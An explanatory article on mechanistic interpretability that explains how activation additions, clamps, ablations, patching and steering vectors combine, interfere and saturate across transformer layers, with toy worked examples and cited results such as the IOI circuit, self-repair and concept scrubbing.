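# How interventions at multiple layers compose, interfere and cancel in transformers

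## What does it mean to edit a transformer in more than one place?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A transformer has a stack of layers, each of which produces vectors of numbers called activations. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can overwrite an activation during a run and see how the prediction changes. Overwriting an activation is called an intervention, or edit, and it doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training.

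People make these edits for two main reasons. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its answers, researchers remove or swap parts of a model to find out which parts a behaviour depends on. Others add vectors to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour, which is known as steering. Both kinds of work often involve several edits at once, and their combined effect frequently differs from the sum of their separate effects. Even a single edit causes changes in later layers that can weaken its effect.

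### The residual stream

A model starts by looking up a vector, the embedding, for each token of the input. This is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two blocks: an attention block and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing mechanisms inside models, write the update at layer $l$ as

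$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

leaving out a normalization step at the input of each block. Both lines only ever add. After the last layer, the stream at any position is therefore

$$r = e + \sum_i c_i$$

where $e$ is the embedding and the $c_i$ are the outputs of everything that wrote to the stream on the way. This picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: layers "read" from it by a linear projection and "write" to it by addition. Whatever an early layer writes stays there for all later ones, unless some layer writes the negative of it.

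*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, such as a whole attention layer, one attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. The outputs add up to the same total at any of these levels of detail, but the level chosen considerably affects what an experiment can find.

An attention block runs several heads in parallel and sums their outputs. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of their contents, transforms the result linearly and adds it to the stream. An upstream edit can change a head's output by changing the contents being averaged or the weights. Because the weights always sum to one, increasing the weight on one position reduces the total weight on the others.

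Heads are also the only components that move information between token positions. An MLP layer acts on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the neurons' activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix. An edit to the stream at the third word of a sentence can therefore change the prediction after the tenth word only if later heads carry its effect there.

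At the end, the model normalizes the stream and converts it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. With RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, the logits are

$$\ell = \frac{r}{\sigma(r)}\, G\, W_U$$

Here $\sigma(r)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $r$, $G$ is a learned gain for each coordinate, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a bias. Apart from the division by $\sigma(r)$, the step from stream to logits is linear.

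In a parallel-attention model such as Pythia-1B, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer take the same input, so the MLP cannot respond to an edit of an attention head in its own layer. Hyper-connections depart further from the standard transformer, replacing the single residual stream with several that mix through learned matrices. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models. The discussion below also assumes a single stream.

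### Kinds of edit

An additive edit adds a fixed vector to whatever is already there. For an activation $h$, a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$,

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

This is the basic form of steering in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), and $v$ is then called a steering vector.

A clamp sets an activation, or its value along one direction, to a chosen value whatever came before. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the one-direction version as

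$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v - u u^{\top} h, \qquad u = v / \lVert v \rVert$$

The last term removes $h$'s component along $v$, and the middle term adds the new amount. Suppose the value along some direction is 2 on one prompt and 7 on another. Adding 5 gives 7 and 12, which preserves the difference between the prompts, while clamping to 5 gives 5 on both. Clamping also removes any difference that an earlier edit made along that direction, whereas an additive edit preserves it.

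*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, clamps features instead of raw directions. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the stream as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The procedure splits the stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, changes one feature's value in the reconstruction, leaves the error unchanged, and runs the later layers on the result. Because it does this at every token position, even a single clamp edits the stream in many places. Interesting results typically required values outside the feature's observed range, but extreme values, such as 100 times the observed maximum, typically made the model produce nonsense.

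An ablation is a clamp meant to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the output the component had on some other input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports noisy results from zero ablation and suggests that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a constant, which zeroing removes along with the information. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies over the chosen inputs.

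Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and its false twin, and look at a unit's value on each. A dose of $+1$ leaves the unit at its own value, $-1$ gives it the value from the partner prompt, and 0 puts it halfway between. If a neuron has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the halfway point is 4, and setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of $-2$. An experimenter who does this to delete the signal instead pushes the neuron well past its value on the false statement. With a different pair of values, setting the neuron to zero could be a different dose.

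### Patching, noising and denoising

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt, and overwrites an activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with its saved value. If the logits move from Rome towards Paris, that output carried information about the landmark. The experiment doesn't show how the model knows that the sentence is English, because both prompts are in English.

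Usually the model shows the behaviour on one prompt, called clean, and doesn't show it on the other, called corrupted. Noising patches a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the clean value was necessary for the behaviour. This is a resample ablation with a carefully chosen source. Denoising patches a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

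Noising and denoising are not symmetric. Suppose a component C fires only if both A and B are on. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of A and B, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising either one does no visible damage, because the other still works. Someone who noised components one at a time in this second case would conclude that neither A nor B mattered.

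Heimersheim and Nanda show a second asymmetry with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings, while denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the results of all the earlier steps.

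*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why noising and denoising estimate different causal quantities. The residual stream provides a bypass around every component. In noising, the bypass carries clean information while the component carries corrupted information, and in denoising it's the other way round. The two quantities therefore differ by an interaction term between the component and its bypass.

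### Direct, indirect and total effect

How much does an edit matter? McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, answer in the notation of causal inference, where $\text{do}(Z = z')$ means forcing the variable $Z$ to the value $z'$. Let $Y$ be an output such as the logit of the correct token, $x$ the prompt, $z$ the component's normal value and $M$ all the other components, with normal values $m$. The total effect lets everything downstream respond:

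$$TE = Y(x \mid \text{do}(Z = z')) - Y(x)$$

The direct effect holds every other component at its normal value, so that the change reaches the output only through the stream itself:

$$DE = Y(x \mid \text{do}(Z = z',\, M = m)) - Y(x)$$

The indirect effect does the reverse. It puts the edited component back to normal and gives the others the values $\tilde m$ that they take under the ablation:

$$IE = Y(x \mid \text{do}(Z = z,\, M = \tilde m)) - Y(x)$$

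The direct effect is therefore defined by an edit in many places, which clamps the component of interest and separately clamps everything else. Only components at the final token position can have a direct effect, because those at earlier positions can affect the output there only through an attention head.

In practice nobody has to run all those clamps. Suppose the normalization factor $\sigma$ keeps its value from the clean run. The logits are then a sum with one term per component, $c_i G W_U / \sigma$, plus the embedding's term. If component $i$ goes from $c_i$ to $c_i'$ and the rest stay put, all the other terms cancel and

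$$DE = \frac{(c_i' - c_i)\, G\, W_U}{\sigma}$$

The direct effect is linear in the component's output, so a researcher can compute it from a single clean run, and the direct effects of several components add. For the same reason, the total effect is exactly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, as long as $\sigma$ stays fixed. Many papers report the direct effect with the opposite sign, as the amount a component contributes to the correct logit when it works normally.

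But $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so an ablation changes it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared the frozen-scale estimate with the direct effect they got by subtracting the head's output and normalizing again. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect. In a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to work with a constant scale, the error was zero, as the algebra requires. So linearity is exact if the scale is constant, but that assumption is rough in at least this model, and most published direct effects rely on it.

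McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer usually had a smaller total effect than direct effect. This held for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, in part because a later attention layer often increased its own contribution (the hydra effect). The result contradicted the expectation they had spelled out, that the total effect of removing a useful component would be at least as large as its direct effect. Ablation removes what the component itself wrote towards the answer, and it also deprives later components of an input they may have been using, which should make them do worse, if anything.

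In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an attention head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Changes downstream make up the other 0.3, an amount Rushing and Nanda call self-repair.

### The task with Mary and John

Much of the evidence on combined edits comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in one small model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In IOI, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that was not repeated. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does this and measured its performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

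The logit difference is a good metric for studying how effects add, because each component adds some amount to it regardless of what the others add, up to normalization. Probabilities don't add this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Two edits whose effects add exactly in logits can therefore appear to interact strongly when measured in probabilities.

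Wang and colleagues searched for the heads involved by working backwards from the logits with path patching, which lets a changed value travel only along chosen paths. Their corrupted prompts kept the grammar but used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They identified a circuit, a set of components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour. It has 26 heads in seven groups.

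| Group | Heads | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass the signal to the last position and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
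| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the name movers' job when those are knocked out |

Researchers refer to single heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so that L9H9, a name mover, is head 9 of layer 9.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads only because they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by just 5%. They then looked for heads that directly affected the output after the ablation and labelled the top eight as backups. Four of these already closely resembled name movers before the ablation.

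That last label has not held up entirely. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each head on 1,000 prompt pairs, with and without the name movers in place. A backup should help more when the name movers are gone, but three of the four backups that resemble name movers (L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10) had about the same effect either way. Other backups did help more. The effect of L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from hurting the task to helping it. The 2022 paper chose its heads by direct effect and the 2026 paper measured total effect, so some of the disagreement may come from the different measures. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the circuit from 2022, but the circuit is still the most common benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms, mainly because few other circuits come with experiments that knocked out whole groups of heads.

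### What several edits leave open

The direct effects of separate edits add up if the normalization scale is held fixed, because the residual stream is a sum. Effects that reach the output through later components may not add up, because attention weights, neurons and normalization factors are nonlinear. The usual measure of this difference is the interaction, which is the joint effect of several edits minus the sum of their separate effects.

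To find out which later layers respond to an edit, if any, McGrath and colleagues compare each later component's direct effect before and after the edit. Ahmad and colleagues instead use a second edit. They clamp an upstream neuron to some dose, then, in that altered run, patch a downstream unit with the value it takes on the partner prompt under the matching clamp. The resulting drop in the model's preference for the right answer is that unit's contribution in the altered model, which they compare with its contribution in the clean model.

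Later layers may respond to an edit in a way that undoes it. In an ablation study, a response that restores the output hides the importance of the removed component. In steering, a response is often the goal, since the added vector is supposed to change what later layers compute. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a case where this worked. After an edit wrote a different stored value at a single token, the model applied the next known operation to the new value. A steering vector that changes an answer may not have given a later step a specific value to use in this way, and the layers after it may carry the change forward or counteract it.

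## How do added vectors and clamped values combine across layers?

Additions leave earlier edits in place, while clamps overwrite some or all of their effect. A made-up model with a single coordinate, which starts at 1, shows the difference exactly. Layer A and then layer B each add −0.5 times their input, so the value goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The table gives the value at each point, after any edit made there.

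| Edit | Before A | Between A and B | After B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Add 2 before A | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Add 2 between A and B | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Add 2 at both points | 3 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Clamp to 3 between A and B | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Add 2 before A, clamp to 3 between A and B | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Adding 2 before A raises the final value by 0.5, while adding 2 between A and B raises it by 1 because only one layer halves it. The effects add, so making both additions raises the final value by 1.5. Clamping to 3 between A and B gives 1.5 whether or not 2 was added before A. In the opposite order, both edits affect the result. Clamping to 3 before A and then adding 2 between A and B gives 1.75, compared with 0.75 for the clamp alone.

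### Small additions

Real layers aren't linear, but for small enough edits they behave almost as if they were. Take a model with $L$ layers, and let $\delta_k$ and $\delta_l$ be vectors added to the stream after layers $k$ and $l$. The final stream then changes by approximately

$$\Delta r \approx J_k\,\delta_k + J_l\,\delta_l, \qquad J_l = (I + A_L)(I + A_{L-1})\cdots(I + A_{l+1})$$

$J_l$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives that give how much each coordinate of the final stream changes per small change in each coordinate of the stream after layer $l$. $A_m$ is the same kind of matrix for the output of layer $m$ alone, and the identity $I$ represents the stream carrying the vector past that layer unchanged. In the made-up model, each $A_m$ is −0.5, so $J$ is 0.25 for an edit before layer A and 0.5 for an edit between the layers.

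Small edits add because all these derivatives come from the clean run, so neither term depends on the other edit. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives the same kind of expansion for a vector that passes through a normalization step and an MLP. The neglected terms grow with the square of the edit, so doubling an edit roughly quadruples the error. With two edits, one of the neglected terms contains their product, and this term is the first source of non-additive effects.

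Multiplying out $J_l$ gives the identity, one term for each later layer, and products of those terms, which represent layers responding to other layers' responses. An early edit has more of these terms than a late one, so the same vector generally has a different effect at each layer, even though the stream always carries an unchanged copy of it.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each separately, to improve the model's answers to maths problems. They then followed the added vectors through the later layers. One layer after the addition, the change in the stream pointed in a similar direction on every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. The similarity fell in later layers, but it stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the end of the model.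 So $J_l$ varies considerably with the text, and a measurement from one prompt may not hold for another.

A vector added after the last layer can affect the output only through the unembedding. In the same model, this vector mostly raised the probability of opening the answer with "To". Appending "To" to each prompt instead gave about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy. Vectors at earlier layers changed the final residual stream in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to each other, but the last-layer vector's change had a similarity of only about 0.21 with theirs.

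*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026), which studies edits to weights instead of activations, reports a related pattern in which the Jacobian between two layers rotates a change by a larger angle the farther apart the layers are.

Unlike in the made-up model, later additions don't always have a stronger effect. *Line of Sight* (2025) studied models that take images as well as text, and found that vectors computed from two classes of image and added at the image tokens had less effect in deeper layers. The researchers proposed that late layers no longer use the image tokens, and tested this by zeroing the stream at those tokens layer by layer. If no later head attends to a position, the entries of $J_l$ that link it to the output are zero, so adding a vector there doesn't change the output.

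A few rules hold exactly, for edits of any size, inside an attention head. The head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can attend to. It sets its weights by comparing the query with the keys, and then averages the values. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, leave position encodings aside and derive what an addition does to each of the three:

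- A vector added to every value reaches the head's output intact, because the weights sum to one.
- A vector added to every key has no effect. It shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, and the softmax ignores a common shift.
- A vector added to the query multiplies the ratio of any two attention weights by an exponential factor. Two query edits therefore multiply each other's effects on that ratio.

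### What a clamp erases, and what gets past it

A clamp's effect on earlier edits depends on how much it covers. Overwriting the whole residual vector at one token position erases all earlier edits to that vector. Suppose someone adds a negative-sentiment vector at the word "film" after layer 3, then resets the whole vector there to its clean value after layer 10. By then, attention heads in layers 4 to 10 have copied information from the edited vector to later words, and the clamp doesn't change those copies. To erase the edit everywhere, the clamp would have to cover the later positions too.

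If both edits are at the last position of the prompt, the clamp erases the addition's effect on the next token, because no later position exists to hold a copy. But when the model generates more text, the new tokens attend to the keys and values that layers 4 to 10 computed at that position before the clamp, so the addition can still influence them.

Clamping a single direction leaves much more in place. If an earlier edit has changed the stream by $d$ just before a clamp along the unit vector $u$, the change that remains after the clamp is $(I - uu^{\top})d$, which is $d$ without its part along $u$. Suppose $u$ is a sentiment direction, and a component before the clamp responded to the negative sentiment by writing a prediction, in some other direction, that a complaint is likely to follow. Clamping sentiment back to neutral leaves that prediction in the stream.

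Two direction clamps at the same place can also interfere with each other. For example, suppose the stream is $(0, 1)$ and the clamped directions are $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Clamping the value along $u_1$ to 3 gives $(3, 1)$. Clamping the value along $u_2$ to 0 then gives $(1.44, -1.08)$, which changes the value along $u_1$ from 3 to 1.44. Both clamps would hold only if the directions were perpendicular or the researcher solved for both targets at once.

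Clamping a component's output stops that component from responding to an earlier edit, but leaves the stream that reaches it unchanged. In the made-up model, suppose someone adds 2 before layer A and fixes B's output at its clean value of −0.25. The final value is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, an increase of 1 over the clean run. Without the clamp, the increase would have been only 0.5, because B's response would have offset half of it. Fixing A's output at its clean value as well gives 2.25, an increase of 2, which is the direct effect of the addition.

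A patched value includes the results of earlier steps, as in the "Nobel Peace" circuit, so patching one component doesn't show whether it computed a result itself or passed on an earlier component's result. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the whole residual stream first, then single components, and finally single paths between components. Patching single paths can distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that boosts or cancels a signal that reaches the output by a separate route, whereas the two look the same in ordinary patching.

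### Removing a direction more than once

Removing a direction means clamping the value along it to zero. Doing this twice in a row at the same place has the same effect as doing it once. Repetition matters only when a layer in between has written along the direction again, which is possible if the same information is present in other directions or at other positions. For example, if a researcher removes a direction for "this text is French", the next layer could detect French from the neighbouring words and write along the direction again.

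Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, found that information removed from AION-1, a transformer that takes images and brightness measurements of galaxies, returned very quickly. They removed from the first block's output the direction that encodes how spread out a galaxy looks. The $R^2$ of a linear probe for this property, a simple predictor trained on the activations, fell from 0.903 to 0. After the second block's attention step, $R^2$ was back to 0.909, against 0.912 in the clean model.

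The recovered copy only partly replaced what was removed. At the end of the encoder, the score of a probe for the galaxy's redshift, a proxy for distance, dropped from 0.918 to 0.865, about five times the loss from a control removal. The probe used the average over all tokens, so individual tokens may have kept the information, which would have made it easy for the second block to recover.

The natural remedy is to remove the direction at every layer. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a version called concept scrubbing, which removes all linearly readable information about a concept from the input of every block. If researchers compute all the removals on the clean model and then apply them together, some of that information may remain, because each removal changes the activations that later ones act on. Concept scrubbing therefore computes the removal for one layer, applies it, runs the next layer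 on the result, and repeats.

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions at every layer left the loss at 0.69. The number of deleted dimensions therefore probably doesn't explain the damage. But scrubbing Pythia 12B raised its loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that, so the repeated removals probably damaged other information too.

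Side effects limit how many times you can repeat a removal. In the language model BERT, an older method called iterative nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds at a single layer and still left some part-of-speech information behind, while the newer method needed to delete only 17 dimensions. According to *LEACE*, using the older method at several layers makes a transformer output gibberish.

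With the newer method, removing part of speech from just one layer of BERT did little harm up to layer 8 and the most harm at layer 11. The paper concludes that the concept matters mainly at layer 11. The astronomy result suggests another possible explanation, that later layers can restore what an early removal takes out.

### Adding a vector at every layer

Repeated additions have the opposite problem, because a vector added early is usually still present when the next one is added. In the made-up model, a neutral review starts at 1 and a positive one at 3, and the aim is to make the neutral review look positive. The gap is 2 before layer A and, in clean runs, 1 between A and B. Adding 2 before A closes the gap. Adding another 1 between the layers, because that was the gap in clean runs, pushes the neutral review to 2.5, while a positive review is at 1.5. The final value is 1.25 instead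 of 0.75, and the total change is twice what it should be.

Many steering methods compute their vectors this way, as the difference between two average activations at each layer of the clean model. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with sequential estimation, which measures the difference at each layer with all the earlier edits applied. In the example, there would be no gap left between A and B, so sequential estimation would add nothing.

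Sequential estimation prevents double counting, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap closes. In the control-theory framework of Nguyen and colleagues, each layer's correction is proportional to the remaining gap, and some of the gap persists if the layers keep disturbing the residual stream. In their tests on an untrained 150-layer model and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the gap leveled off above zero. Adding a correction for the accumulated past gaps removed the remainder, but only after a large overshoot. Adding another term that responds to how quickly the gap is changing reduced the overshoot.

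Overshooting can be visible in a model's output. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, added emotion vectors at layers 0, 8 and 24 of the speech model Moshi, with smaller additions at deeper layers. When the model read out fixed sentences, an emotion classifier gave the sad version an average sadness score of 0.650, compared with 0.448 for recordings of people speaking sadly. Adding at three layers can't fully explain the overshoot, because the angry and surprised versions used the same schedule and reached only 25% and 30% of the scores for real speech.

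Repeating an addition at every token doesn't build up in the same way. In a model that generates text from left to right, a vector added after layer 16 at one token can alter the stream after layer 16 at the next token only by changing which token comes next, because layers up to 16 only attend to activations from before the edit. Measurements in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) fit this. The effect of an addition at layer 16 was still clear at layer 31 of the same step but hardly carried over to layer 16 of the next step, so continuous steering requires a new addition at each token.

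### How a large vector shrinks everything else

Adding a vector usually makes the stream longer, so the normalization before each block and before the logits reduces everything that was already there. If the added vector $\alpha v$ is perpendicular to the stream $h$, the new length is

$$\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert = \sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + \alpha^2 \lVert v \rVert^2}$$

and the old contents shrink by the ratio of the old length to the new one.

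In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), adding a vector of length 1,000 to a Qwen model's stream made the stream 1.57 times as long on generated tokens, where its average length had been about 840. The formula gives 1.55. Everything else in the stream therefore entered the next block at about 64% of its usual size. On prompt tokens, the stream's average length was about 1,577, for which the formula gives a factor of only 1.18. The same steering strength can therefore change the stream by quite different amounts at different tokens.

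Adding a second vector of the same length, perpendicular to both the first and the stream, would reduce the first one's normalized size by about a fifth. Large additions can interfere with each other this way even if no attention head or neuron responds to them.

For small edits the problem nearly disappears. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the Jacobian of RMSNorm, here without the learned gain, as

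$$J_{\text{RMS}} = \frac{1}{\sigma(h)}\left(I - \frac{hh^{\top}}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\right)$$

The bracket removes the part of the edit that points along the stream, since normalization undoes any change in length. The factor in front divides the rest by the size of the stream. Adding a perpendicular vector one tenth as long as the stream lengthens the stream by 0.5%, so it hardly changes the stream's other contents after normalization.

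A learned normalization step can weaken particular vectors much more than the general formula suggests. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for layer 23 or 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on maths problems was only about 21%, compared with 35.5% for layer 22. They traced the shortfall to the normalization at the input of layer 25.

What happens if the strength keeps growing? Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

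$$\ell(\alpha) = \text{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\,W_U$$

where LN is the final normalization and $R(\alpha)$ is the combined response of the later layers. Because those layers only receive normalized inputs, $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded while $\alpha v$ grows without limit. The logits therefore approach $\text{LN}(v)\,W_U$, which doesn't depend on the prompt at all. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Across eleven models, the loss on ordinary text grew roughly with the square of the strength near zero and levelled off at large strengths, as the theory predicts.

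Restoring the stream's original length after each addition doesn't reliably help. The later blocks would normalize the stream anyway, and the steering vector takes up the same share of it before and after rescaling. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared the options on seven models, for sentiment and other concepts. Rescaling after a fixed addition made little difference. For strong edits that turned the stream to a set angle, letting it grow by 20% lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping the length fixed. The steering effect differed by at most about 2.5 percentage points between the two.

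Lengthening the whole stream doesn't change what the next block receives after normalization. The benefit must therefore have a different explanation from the one Aparin and Gaintseva suggest, which is that a longer vector has more room for other information. One possible explanation is that the outputs of later blocks are smaller relative to a longer stream, so they change its direction less.

### Adding a feature or clamping it

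The features of a sparse autoencoder allow both kinds of edit. Each feature $f$ has a decoder direction $d_f$, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction per unit of its value $z_f$. Adding the feature changes the stream to $h + c\,d_f$, with the same $c$ on every token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the clamp to a target $\alpha$. Because the decoder is linear and the reconstruction error stays the same, everything else cancels:

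$$\tilde h = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

A feature clamp is an addition whose size depends on the token. If a feature for French text already has the target value, the clamp does nothing, while a fixed addition pushes it further.

Clamping an autoencoder feature also differs from clamping the direction $d_f$, because the autoencoder's encoder determines $z_f$. Jørgensen and Hansen used autoencoders that set a feature to zero whenever its raw value is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, the target is 5, and the encoder measures the stream's component along the unit vector $d_f$. If that component is 3, the clamp adds 2 and the result is 5. If it is 1.5, the encoder sets the French feature to zero, so the clamp adds 5 and the result is 6.5. A clamp on a feature can therefore leave a weak earlier edit to that feature in place, as part of the reconstruction error.

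*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, steered features by addition for its main results and also tested clamps. One was a "minimum clamp", which raises a feature only when it is below the target, so that a stronger earlier push would survive. This variant made no significant difference to performance.

Jørgensen and Hansen later got much better results on the same benchmark by clamping features in Gemma 2. Their results came close to those of a light form of fine-tuning, but not to those of prompting the model. They also selected the features with labelled data and tuned the strength for each feature separately, so the improvement doesn't show that clamping is better than adding.

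At high strengths, clamping a feature has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector. The experiments in *Scaling Monosemanticity* typically clamped features to between −10 and 10 times their observed maximum. The researchers suspected that they needed such large values because they changed one feature at a time, when several related features would normally be active together. A clamp to 10 times the maximum adds between 9 and 10 times the maximum on any token where the feature is within its observed range, which is almost a fixed addition. The two methods differ most when switching a feature off. A clamp to zero subtracts the feature's activation on each token, which a fixed vector can't do because the activation varies between tokens.

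## When do the effects of two interventions fail to add up?

Two edits interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of the effects that each has alone. Let $Y(S)$ be the output, for example the logit difference, after a researcher makes all the edits in a set $S$, and let $E(S) = Y(S) - Y(\emptyset)$ be their joint effect. The interaction between edits $a$ and $b$ is

$$I(a,b) = E(\{a,b\}) - E(\{a\}) - E(\{b\})$$

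The interaction is also the amount by which $a$ changes the effect of $b$, since $E(\{a,b\}) - E(\{a\})$ is the effect of $b$ once $a$ is in place. By the same argument, it's the amount by which $b$ changes the effect of $a$.

In the made-up model with one coordinate, every layer was linear and every interaction between additions was zero. Suppose layer A still adds −0.5 times its input, but layer B now removes the part of its input above 1.

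| Edit | Before A | Between A and B | After B | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Add 2 before A | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Add 2 between A and B | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Add 2 at both points | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Either addition alone raises the output to the cap, so making both has no further effect, and the interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5. Adding only 0.2 at each point gives separate effects of 0.1 and 0.2 and a joint effect of 0.3, their sum. Adding 0.4 at each point gives separate effects of 0.2 and 0.4, but a joint effect of 0.5 rather than 0.6. Neither addition of 0.4 reaches the cap alone, so a researcher could not detect the cap from the separate measurements.

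Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, observed saturation in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. Gradients from the clean run predicted the effects of combined edits with an $R^2$ of 0.94 at one strength, but only 0.82 when the edits were 1.6 times as strong, because the real effects had levelled off. Multiplying all the predictions by a single fitted factor raised the 0.82 to 0.96. Most of the error therefore came from the effects shrinking by a similar factor, which is easier to correct than interactions between particular pairs of edits.

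### Three or more edits

With three edits, the pairwise interactions may not account for the joint effect either. Inclusion and exclusion gives an interaction for any set $T$ of edits, and the joint effect of a set is the sum of these terms over its non-empty subsets:

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, E(R), \qquad E(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I(T)$$

For a single edit, $I$ is the edit's own effect. For three, it is the joint effect minus the three pair effects plus the three single effects. Suppose a third edit in the saturating model adds another 2 between A and B. Applying any one, any two or all three of the edits then raises the output by 0.5, so each pair has an interaction of −0.5 and the triple has one of 0.5 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 0.5. Adding up only the single effects and pair interactions would predict that all three edits together have no effect, when they actually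 raise the output by 0.5.

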